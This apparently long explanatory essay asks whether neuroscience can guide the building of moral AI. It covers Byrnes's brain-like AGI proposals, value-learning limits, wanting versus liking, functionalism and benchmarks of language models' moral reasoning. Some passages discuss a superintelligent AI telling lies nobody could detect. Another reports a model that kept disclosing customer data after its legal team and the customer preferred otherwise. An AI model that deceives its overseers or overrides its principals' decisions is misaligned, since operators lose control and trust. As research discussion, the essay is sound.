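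In 2026, after several months applying these ideas to AGI, Byrnes set out three worries. One is whom the AI would care about. Human sympathy depends partly on crude cues such as faces and voices, so people can be indifferent to slaves and feel tenderness towards teddy bears. Sympathy Reward makes another person's pain unpleasant, which also gives people a motive to avoid sympathizing, by looking away or deciding that the sufferer deserves it. Byrnes would tune an AI to care about people and let animals benefit as far as people want them to. Anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right will object that this builds a human failing into the AI.

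Byrnes also worries that good conduct may depend on some chance of being caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and ashamed. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining discovery might not deter it. But Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, while he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. This suggests that he cares about being honest and not just about avoiding anger. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for decades and, in his view, stayed fairly sane and humble. He concludes that virtue can survive extreme inequality of power, but only under the right conditions. One man's introspection and one politician's career are slight evidence about how a mind that no one could ever check would behave.

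The last worry is that an AI's desires about outcomes might slowly defeat the principles that hold them back. An AI that wanted both universal bliss and to follow social norms could change the norms little by little until they permitted what it wanted. Byrnes replies optimistically that an AI with that much foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. He adds that overwhelming sympathy would make the AI ruthless and almost none would have no effect, so some strength in between should make it kind without letting sympathy take over. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, and the gap is serious because the two extremes don't guarantee a safe middle. The AI might go straight from too little sympathy to too much, and the dangerous level might fall as the AI becomes more powerful.

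### The evidence from animals

*Asterisk* cites several findings in support of the theory. One, reported by Fei Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023, is that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That would be expected if those regions contained many specific evolved instructions while the cortex relied on learning. But those regions also regulate temperature, sleep, hunger and breathing, which might need many cell types anyway.

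Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive a mouse to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit in the same region that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. This is good evidence that the steering subsystem contains social drives, at least in mice. Byrnes's account of morality also requires such drives to become attached to abstract ideas, such as being a fraud.

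Songbirds offer the closest parallel to that step. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry a reward signal, respond to whether each note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal, and the bird performs what it has already learned. So a brain can compute reward by comparing behaviour with something it learned earlier, and can change how it does this depending on who is listening. But the song is a single skill with a clear standard of success. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. That fits the idea of many assessors, but it doesn't show that any of these neurons handles a social concept.

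Studies of rats come closer to compassion. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they feel friendly towards. Byrnes accepts that his circuit may not be needed to explain this, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. Nobody has yet found the neurons that would distinguish friend from enemy in his scheme, though he supposes they are among the hundreds of little-studied cell groups in the hypothalamus. *Asterisk* is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it would take huge brain-mapping projects.

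Researchers also dispute how much of moral motivation is innate. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the view that people inherit specialised mental machinery for processing rules, and proposes that cultural evolution explains more. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks that even status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, and he derives norm-following from a more general reward for approval. But if moral motivation comes mostly from culture, an engineer who copied only the innate part would miss most of what makes people behave well.

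### Will advanced AI be brain-like?

This view constrains how an AI must be built only if the AI is brain-like, by which Byrnes means that it learns continuously, plans with an internal model of the world and gets its motives from a reward function. Developers of language models instead start by training them to predict human text. According to *Asterisk*, if such models can reach general intelligence without becoming more brain-like, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety".

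Byrnes expects that they can't, even with far more reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. That position was harder to hold by late 2026 than when he first took it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the model Claude Fable 5 had helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, with a counterexample. In September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results on decades-old problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography, and an unreleased version of Claude made a major advance in work on the Riemann hypothesis.

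Byrnes had already changed how he puts his view. In June 2026 he wrote that he regretted using the word "plateau" for the future of language models. He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better and aren't going to take over the world. He now claims that language models may improve indefinitely at some things and remain bad at others that matter more, such as inventing a new approach to AI. He thinks language models will help with that only in the way that good software tools do, and that people will do most of the inventing.

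Mathematical discoveries count somewhat against this version, because finding the idea that solves a famous old problem used to look like something a text predictor would never do. They don't refute it, since anyone can check a finished proof, whereas judging whether a new research direction is a good one takes time. Byrnes has also said that he has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to, so readers must piece it together from scattered posts. That is a real weakness, because the relevance of his whole programme to today's AI depends on that case.

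Other prominent researchers share his view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that larger language models alone won't reach human-level AI, and Sutskever as saying that the field has returned to an "age of research". Much of the argument concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Dwarkesh Patel, who calls its absence a huge problem, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks the problem may be easier to solve than it seems.

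But even if language models fall short, their successor need not resemble a brain. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main steps that led to current models to argue that needing another one wouldn't put AGI far in the future. The two most recent, human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, both kept the language model and added to it. If the next step does the same, the resulting system could learn continuously and pursue rewards while still getting most of its knowledge, and perhaps its values, from human writing.

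In response to Byrnes's 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a reader suggested that a system built on imitation of people might keep human-like goals as it grew more powerful. Byrnes maintains in the post that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models even if it came out of research on them. Which of them is right about a system trained on human text and then at length on rewards would depend on how much of its motivation still came from the text. The more of it came from the rewards, the more the system's makers would need to worry about the problem Byrnes is trying to solve.

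## The view that brain science helps identify what people value

Byrnes studies the brain to find out which rewards an AI should have. Some researchers think brain science can also help identify what an AI should try to achieve for people, which engineers need to know even if they don't copy the brain's rewards. These researchers treat brain findings as evidence about what people value, so the AI itself could be a language model or any other kind of system.

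The case for this view begins with a weakness in value learning. People often act against their own aims, so an AI that learns their values from their behavior must separate their goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behavior is enough on its own to do this.

### Goals and mistakes

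Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation according to what the person values. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The AI sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if

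p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns, like a × b = 12. Any reward function will fit if it is paired with a planner that produces π whatever the person values. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows π perfectly.

Suppose someone eats cake on seven evenings out of ten, and after five of those seven, they say the next morning that they regret it. An AI that does their shopping has to decide when to buy cake.

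| Reading | What the person wants | What the mistakes are | Evenings with cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices are right | Cake on the seven evenings they ate it | The five regrets | 7 |
| The regrets are right | Cake on the two evenings they ate it without regret | Eating it on the other five | 2 |
| Everything is backwards | Cake on the three evenings they went without | All ten choices | 3 |

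All three readings fit the same record. On the first, the regret might be guilt picked up from diet advertisements, and the AI should buy the cake and perhaps offer some reassurance. On the second, the AI should keep cake out of the house on the five bad evenings. On the third, the person reliably does the opposite of what they want. If an evening counts as +1 when the person does what they want and −1 when they don't, the ten evenings add up to 10 on the first reading, 0 on the second and −10 on the third.

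Nobody would believe the third reading, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler theories, the usual way scientists reject such readings, doesn't rule it out. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. Reversing the sign of the reward in a sensible pair, and having the planner seek low scores instead of high ones, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. A person's values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

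Some absurd pairs are probably even simpler than the sensible one. A program in which people always want exactly what they do needs no information about human error. A realistic one has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture, but if it is right, a preference for simplicity favours the first reading of the cake record over the second for no good reason.

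They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must already share some of these, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations among the reasons to use feedback instead. But learning from feedback also requires a model of how people form the preferences they express, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. For example, the cake eater's regrets are a kind of feedback, and the AI still has to decide how far to trust them.

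### Wanting and liking

The proof concerns behaviour, so evidence from inside the brain might help. The most relevant work is by Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, who has separated wanting something from liking it. People usually assume the two go together.

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Like babies and apes, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions involved in reward. The rats never ate or drank on their own. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats. They had apparently lost the motivation to get the reward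 while keeping the pleasure.

Berridge calls the motivation "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", with quotation marks because either can occur without awareness. "Wanting" often comes in bursts set off by a cue, such as the smell of a bakery. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Injecting an opioid drug into a hotspot can double or triple the "liking" reactions to sweetness. Dopamine in the same place increases only "wanting".

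An animal can also start "wanting" something before it has experienced any pleasure from it. Rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they found the lever repulsive. When experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time, the lever immediately became attractive. An AI that had watched only their earlier behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they still wanted to avoid the lever.

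Some of the evidence comes from humans. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet foods as normally pleasant even when they are apathetic about getting them. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An AI would infer a preference if it watched them and no preference if it asked them, but in neither case would it learn that they were working for something that gave them no noticeable pleasure.

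Berridge also mentions a man in Germany whose doctors had implanted an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. When they first switched it on, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. He may have enjoyed it, but it would be odd to explain the visit by a long-standing love of cathedrals.

The same split may occur with cake. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* describes how motivation to eat can increase without a matching increase in enjoyment, especially when there are cues for tasty food. If good measurements showed strong "wanting" and little "liking" on the five regretted evenings, they would support the second reading, that those evenings were mistakes. If the person enjoyed the cake equally on all seven evenings, that would support the first reading but not prove it, because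 people can enjoy cake and still care more about their health.

Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive desire, which depends on memories and on what a person expects an action to achieve. A parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may feel no pleasure and no pull towards the cot, yet few people would say the parent doesn't value the baby. So an AI that looked only for pleasure would miss much of what people care about.

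Nobody can yet make the cake measurements precisely. Researchers located the hotspots by injecting drugs into rats' brains, and Berridge estimates the hotspots' size in people by scaling up from the rat. Researchers also dispute the theory's scope. Robinson and Berridge (2026) defend it in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* against those who think opioid addiction works differently. Anyone who wanted to build an AI on such findings would first need to see them replicated.

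### Why longer visits may not mean happier users

The cake problem already affects companies that choose what people see online. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl to be kind, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

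In their model, two systems control the user. System 1 is impulsive, and with probability p it makes the user go on to the next item without thinking. The authors call p "moreishness". System 2 looks ahead. After each item it still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough it gets nothing further from the visit. Each item that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected length of the visit in items is

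T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to system 2 is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those that the user went on to look at anyway.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user looks at five items and gains 5. If the company finds more interesting material, raising q to 0.875, the visit lengthens to eight items and the gain rises to 8. If the company instead makes the material harder to put down, raising p to 0.75, the visit also lengthens to eight items, but the gain falls to 5 − 3 = 2. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart, even if it wants its users to be happy.

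If the company keeps increasing moreishness, p, and changes nothing else, visits reach their maximum length of ten items when p is 5/6. At that point the user gains nothing from visiting. Any further increase makes visiting worse than staying away, so the user suddenly quits.

Kleinberg and his colleagues don't claim that p is always harmful, since material that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable. They also didn't derive the two systems from brain data. Their model helps the case for neuroscience by showing how much a company could learn from even a rough measure of why a user kept going. But they treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. That assumption seems right for crisps, but less so for a workaholic whose careful plans leave no time for friends and who sometimes phones one on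 impulse.

### Starting with mammals

If an AI must begin with assumptions about what people want, brain science might supply some good ones. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values are made up of the drives people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the shared drives, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammals (seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play) and placed them mostly in older brain regions below the cortex.

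Sarma and Hay would give an AI a rough model of these drives and let it work out the rest by observing people. They think some conflicts over values may be easier to settle at the level of drives. For example, if one friend wants Indian food and another Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both.

They also argue that an AI with a better starting guess can learn from fewer examples, which matters if it acts in the world while it learns. One of their examples is a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but hasn't learned that the family loves it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the robot is three times as likely to see someone stroke the cat if the cat is a companion as if it is food. A robot that starts with a 1% probability that the cat is a companion needs nine such observations to reach 99%. One that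 starts at 50%, because it has prior information that mammals form bonds, needs five.

The starting guess matters so much for the cake eater because the three readings predict exactly the same behaviour, so no evening's evidence is more likely on one than on another. By the same arithmetic, an AI that begins by giving the first two readings equal odds will still give them equal odds after a thousand evenings. In such cases the starting guess decides the answer, and watching more evenings would never correct a mistaken one.

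Sarma and Hay report no experiment, and it is unclear how much their seven drives would help identify what people value. Mammals share rage as well as care, but most people wouldn't want an AI to treat satisfying their rage as one of their goals. The drives also leave out whatever values people get from culture, and Sarma and Hay accept that an AI that started from the mammalian values might not develop these.

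### Values as concepts with feelings attached

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) argues that an AI learning human values needs more than a list of preferences, because a list leaves out the reasons for them. For example, American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. An AI that knew only that people preferred the old rule would have had to oppose air travel. It would have needed to know why people cared about owning land to see that planes passing high overhead did them little harm.

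Sotala describes values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded. The person eventually comes to care about those situations for their own sake. In his view, the feeling attached to a concept carries at least part of the brain's value function, which is its running estimate of future reward. He points out that such feelings spread, so someone who is attacked on a street may come to dread the thought of walking there, much as a reinforcement learner lowers its estimate for the steps that lead to a bad result.

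An AI could therefore learn what a person finds rewarding, map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use that map to predict how they would rank outcomes. It would use the same method to judge its own plans. It might be able to make someone easy to satisfy by altering their brain, but most people would hate that idea, so the AI would rule it out.

Sotala has to choose between the two processes that Berridge separated, and he chooses "liking" because "wanting" without "liking" seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. He admits that his account is too vague to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to stop wanting the drug. The brain may also have several reward-learning systems. If they assign the cake different values, his definition doesn't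 settle which system's values count as the person's.

### Is it only a technical problem?

Some contributors to online forums on AI safety argue that the human brain is a working example of a system with human values, so scientists can discover those values by experiment, with very little philosophy. They hope researchers can understand values, or the processes that generate them, separately from the rest of the brain. If values depend on the whole brain, they expect other approaches to fail as well, because any simpler system would leave something out.

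That last step is doubtful, because an AI could predict people's judgements accurately without reproducing every process behind them. Another objection is that human moral reasoning may work only in human circumstances. One critic compares it to a puddle, which fits its hole perfectly but would change shape in a different one. The same reasoning in a far more powerful mind might reach different conclusions. The optimists reply that finding out what shapes people's values is still a technical task, however hard. But researchers must first decide which processes in the brain to count as values, and it isn't obvious that they can do that by experiment.

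### When a brain signal counts as a value

Many neuroscientists would say they have already found signals of value. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in the vmPFC, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum varies with how much people value things as different as money, smells, faces and views. This suggests that the brain compares them in a common currency. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to a smell associated with a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, so they can't be registering the smell alone.

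The difficulty is that researchers rely on subjects' choices to decide which signals to call "value". As *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* explains, they have subjects choose between goods, infer from the choices how much each good is worth to the subject, and use those figures to interpret neural activity. If they studied the cake eater this way, they would look for activity that was high on the seven evenings when the person chose cake. They might then report that the person's brain valued cake on those evenings, but they would have assumed the first reading from the start.

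Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, add that these signals only correlate with value and might instead reflect attention, a planned movement or how vigorously the animal is about to act. They also warn of circularity. If researchers explain every odd choice by saying that the value must have changed at that moment, the concept of value adds nothing to what the choices already show.

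Experiments that interfere with the brain go beyond correlation, but they haven't settled whether value signals cause choices. *Neuronal origins* cites work that used electrical stimulation to link value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex causally to choices, but *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the result in its title. Both results could be right if different parts of the region have different functions. Even a clear causal link would show only that a signal helps produce choices, as Berridge's "wanting" also does.

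Hayden and Niv suspect that the brain often chooses without calculating values. A person might compare two options on the most important feature and consider the next feature only if the first doesn't settle the choice. People who choose by such rules can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of fixed values would produce. Hayden and Niv also cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, the cake eater's brain may not contain a fixed value for cake. This is a serious problem for Sotala, whose definition assumes that the brain has a value function. It is less of a problem for Berridge, who needs only the claim that pleasure and motivation can occur without each other.

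Brain data therefore don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. In principle, even the backwards reading is still possible, since someone could insist that the "liking" signal is displeasure and that the rest of the brain drives the animal to seek it. We rule this out by assuming that an animal licking its lips at sugar is experiencing something good. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it isn't a finding about the brain.

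The dispute between the other two readings is harder to settle, because it depends on whether a person's values lie in their pleasures, their urges or their considered judgements. Neuroscientists may one day be able to measure how strong each of these was on a given evening, but the measurements won't show which, if any, the AI should serve. They would still narrow the problem, leaving people to choose among a few identifiable processes instead of an unlimited number of planners and reward functions. In the cake example, asking the person on a calm morning what help they would like may work almost as well and be much cheaper. Brain evidence would add most when people sincerely misreport what they are doing, as the cocaine users did.

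## The view that the mechanism matters little

Some philosophers and engineers think that building a moral AI requires no neuroscience, or at least that nobody has to copy anything from the brain. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy made this case in a comment on Allen's online essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). He wrote that we want machines that respond to complicated and unfamiliar situations as a wise and virtuous person would. They needn't follow moral principles to do so, because people mostly don't have any that settle such cases. Jurors, for example, decide case by case whether someone was negligent. A machine also needn't feel everything that a wise person feels. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to drive a stranger to hospital will regret missing it, but Dancy thought it "enough if the machines can select the appropriate option".

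### Putnam's argument from pain

In the 1950s some philosophers held that sensations simply are brain processes, in the way that water is H₂O. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, everything that is water is H₂O, and the reverse. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that pain can't be like this. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ a great deal. If pain were one kind of brain state, all these animals would have to share that state whenever they were in pain. So would any robot or Martian that could feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in three lines:

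1. At least some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different forms.
2. If a kind of mental state can do that, it isn't identical to any one of those forms.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state aren't identical to any one physical kind.

Functionalists hold that different pains all count as pain because they play the same causal role. Injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that something is wrong, the wish for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. On this view, any state with those causes and effects is pain, just as anything that does the job of catching mice is a mousetrap.

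A functionalist can describe moral disapproval in the same way. Seeing someone cheat tends to cause it. Combined with beliefs about whether the cheat had an excuse, it leads to blame, refusal to join in, and guilt if one did the cheating oneself. In people, the vmPFC may play part of this role. If quite different parts played the same role in a computer, the functionalist would say the computer disapproved of cheating.

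Applied to AI, Putnam's argument means that we can't infer what every mind needs from what Elliot's brain needed. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be identical to one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as there is one winning lottery number per week but a different one each week. This reply doesn't constrain engineers either, because if brain facts about pain or guilt hold only for creatures with that kind of brain, they don't apply to a machine.

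The argument doesn't settle how much of the human mind belongs in the role. Misselhorn (2022) notes in *Artificial Moral Agents* that functionalists disagree about this. Some take the role from common sense and count only outwardly visible causes and effects and a few familiar links between mental states. Others take it from scientific psychology, and their descriptions can go down to the level of neurons. If part of the role of concern is that another's distress counts as one's own, a functionalist would have to require something like the coupling term in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing program, but not the hunger or the body.

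### Morality without a mind

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen wanted a standard that engineers could use while philosophers still disagreed about minds. They rate a device by its autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer has neither, an autopilot has plenty of autonomy but little sensitivity, and MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, is the reverse. They call the morality of a child safety lock merely operational because the lock reflects a moral concern, but its designer did all the thinking.

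Operational morality is good enough while designers can foresee every situation. Once they can't, according to Wallach in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, the machine needs *functional morality*, weighing a range of moral considerations itself when it chooses what to do. A ban on favouring well-insured patients would give Crable's surgery-booking program operational morality, but the program would need functional morality to handle a form of unfairness its makers had never thought of. Wallach (2007) thought that whether a machine also needed emotions might depend on its purpose.

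Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defended what they call "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt, and can alter the rules by which it changes. It needs no feelings, free will or mental states. An observer judges it morally by choosing observable features of its conduct and setting a threshold on them. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

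For the booking program, the observable might be the number of less urgent patients who get surgery before a more urgent one, and the threshold might be zero. A program that made 9,999 fair bookings and one unfair one would then be evil, which is a harsh but clear standard. Floridi and Sanders separate this verdict from responsibility, so one can call the software evil without blaming it.

The weak point is the choice of observables. If the hospital's log leaves out how urgent each case was, no unfair booking will show up in it. The definition also covers all the agent's actions, including future ones, which nobody can observe.

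### Three different claims

People who say that the mechanism doesn't matter may mean three different things. Misselhorn gives the example of a care system for an elderly man who lives alone. If he hasn't moved for a while, the system must decide how long to wait before calling his relatives, balancing his health against his privacy and independence.

| Claim | What has to be right about the care system | A brain finding that could matter |
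|---|---|---|
| Only behaviour matters | It calls at the right times | Evidence of what the man really values |
| The functional organisation matters, but not the hardware | Something in it does the work that concern does in a good carer | Elliot's knowledge no longer guided his decisions |
| The algorithm matters, but needn't be the human one | Its way of deciding will also work in unfamiliar homes | People feel less empathy for strangers |

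Someone who thinks only behaviour matters can ignore most of neuroscience. The main exception is evidence about which behaviour is good, because they still need a target. Elliot's case also gives testers a reason to watch what the care system does instead of asking it what it would do.

The claim about organisation makes many more brain findings relevant. Knowing how a system is organised can help predict its behaviour in ways that a physical description can't. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn showed this with the example of a pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and wants can guess the next digit, but a record of muscle contractions wouldn't help. On this view, lesion studies matter when they reveal separate roles that people ordinarily treat as one. Berridge's rats stopped seeking food but still enjoyed it, which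 suggests that an engineer should treat motivation and pleasure as separate, though the fact that dopamine drives one of them doesn't matter on this view. The claim could even imply that aligned AI requires a particular mechanism, provided that "mechanism" means a role and not a piece of tissue, so its supporters may disagree with Damasio less than they expect.

Supporters of the claim about algorithms don't ask for human-like roles. The care system might estimate the chance of a fall from its motion sensors, or it might imitate the decisions of experienced nurses. Either method could be fine, but they would fail in different situations, and someone should know which one the system uses. These supporters treat the brain as a worked example whose faults are well documented.

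### How well current models judge

When moral AI was still hypothetical, researchers expected that it would need a theory of ethics written as code, values inferred from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of how children learn right from wrong. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, observe that training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. Nobody designed a vmPFC, a body or social drives into these models, so if they judge well, good moral judgment doesn't require designing in any of those things.

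Dancy had partly predicted this when he suggested that neural networks might learn from past cases under guidance, as children do, and that one machine's practical skill could then be copied in full to another. Misselhorn was warier, writing in 2022 that machines that learn morality are hard to predict and explain, and belong only in tightly controlled laboratories. Language models learn in roughly this way, and their developers have released them to the public.

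Zhu and Lazar tested the models with MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. When models wrote free-form analyses, the strong ones covered only about 60–75% of those points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because the philosophers had made lists while the models had written essays, so they asked the models to make lists too. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points in its lists, against 70.9% in its essays. Even LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%, against 54.4%.

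The small model's score may mean that basic moral knowledge is easy to get from text, or that a long list of sensible considerations will match most of any other such list. A second philosopher's list for the same cases would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Zhu and Lazar had none. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, and rewriting them raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. But one AI model proposed the rewrites and another reviewed them, so models helped loosen a test used to grade models.

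The descriptions of the dilemmas also make the relevant facts obvious. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had criticised earlier tests for this, and for rarely checking whether a model detects when it needs more information. Lazar worked on both papers, and he and Zhu limit their optimism to structured cases. They cite a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer is fairly clear.

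### How steadily they act

A model can list considerations well without acting on them. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models a job and made each one decide what to do. In one scenario, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. Its instructions forbid it to step in before a manager approves, but waiting may let the chemicals escape. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier refused one because of the cost. In the last, a customer of a financial service asks what happens to their data, and the model can answer directly or, as its employer prefers, just link to the privacy policy.

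Libert and his colleagues didn't say which choice was right in the basic versions. They asked whether a model chose consistently. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and raised the stakes in five steps, then ran each combination 100 times. They scored four things: whether paraphrasing left the choice alone, whether rising stakes pushed it in one direction, whether the model avoided coin-flips, and whether it took the obvious option once everyone involved agreed on one. If a model acts in a share p of the runs at some level of stakes, its score for avoiding coin-flips at that level is

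1 − 4p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the model always makes the same choice. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

No model did well on every test. For eight of the nine, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one test. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points, so it acted nearly every time with one wording and almost never with another. Doing well on one task also didn't mean doing well on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data question.

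Steadiness could also make a model stubborn. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told customers the details at every level of sensitivity, and sometimes continued to after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. In the versions where everyone agreed, it chose the agreed option only about 72% of the time.

Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and the nine models don't include later ones such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Libert and his colleagues also didn't test people, whose choices might shift with the wording too, though perhaps not by as much as 99 points. Still, the results are a problem for everyone who thinks the mechanism matters little. This behaviour isn't good enough for those who think only behaviour matters. Those who think organisation matters need a stable state that plays the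 role of a moral commitment, and it is unclear that these models have one. Libert and colleagues consider two explanations. A model may have a settled policy that superficial features sometimes disturb, in which case further training could help. Or it may have no underlying policy and only predict text in a way that depends on the wording.

### Is the mind really realised in many ways?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) dispute Putnam's opening premise, arguing that philosophers have mistaken ordinary variation for multiple realisation. A genuine case needs "relevantly the same function performed in relevantly different ways", as with the eyes of insects and mammals.

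In a famous experiment, researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, but noticeably worse than other ferrets. The different brain was doing a somewhat different job, so the experiment is not a real example of the same function in a new physical form. Polger and Shapiro think that most supposed examples fail for similar reasons, and that real ones are much rarer than functionalists need.

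Animals on Earth share ancestors, so one would expect them to share mechanisms even if others would work just as well. Multiple realisation could therefore be rare among animals and still be possible in one machine, which is all an engineer needs. Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about what is possible need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

They also insist, more damagingly, that two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances without performing the same psychological function. A model may answer questions about promises as a decent person would, but its answers don't show that anything in it does what a decent person's commitment does. This doesn't affect the claim about behaviour, but people who care about how a system is organised can't use good test scores as proof of its organisation.

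### Acting for the right reasons

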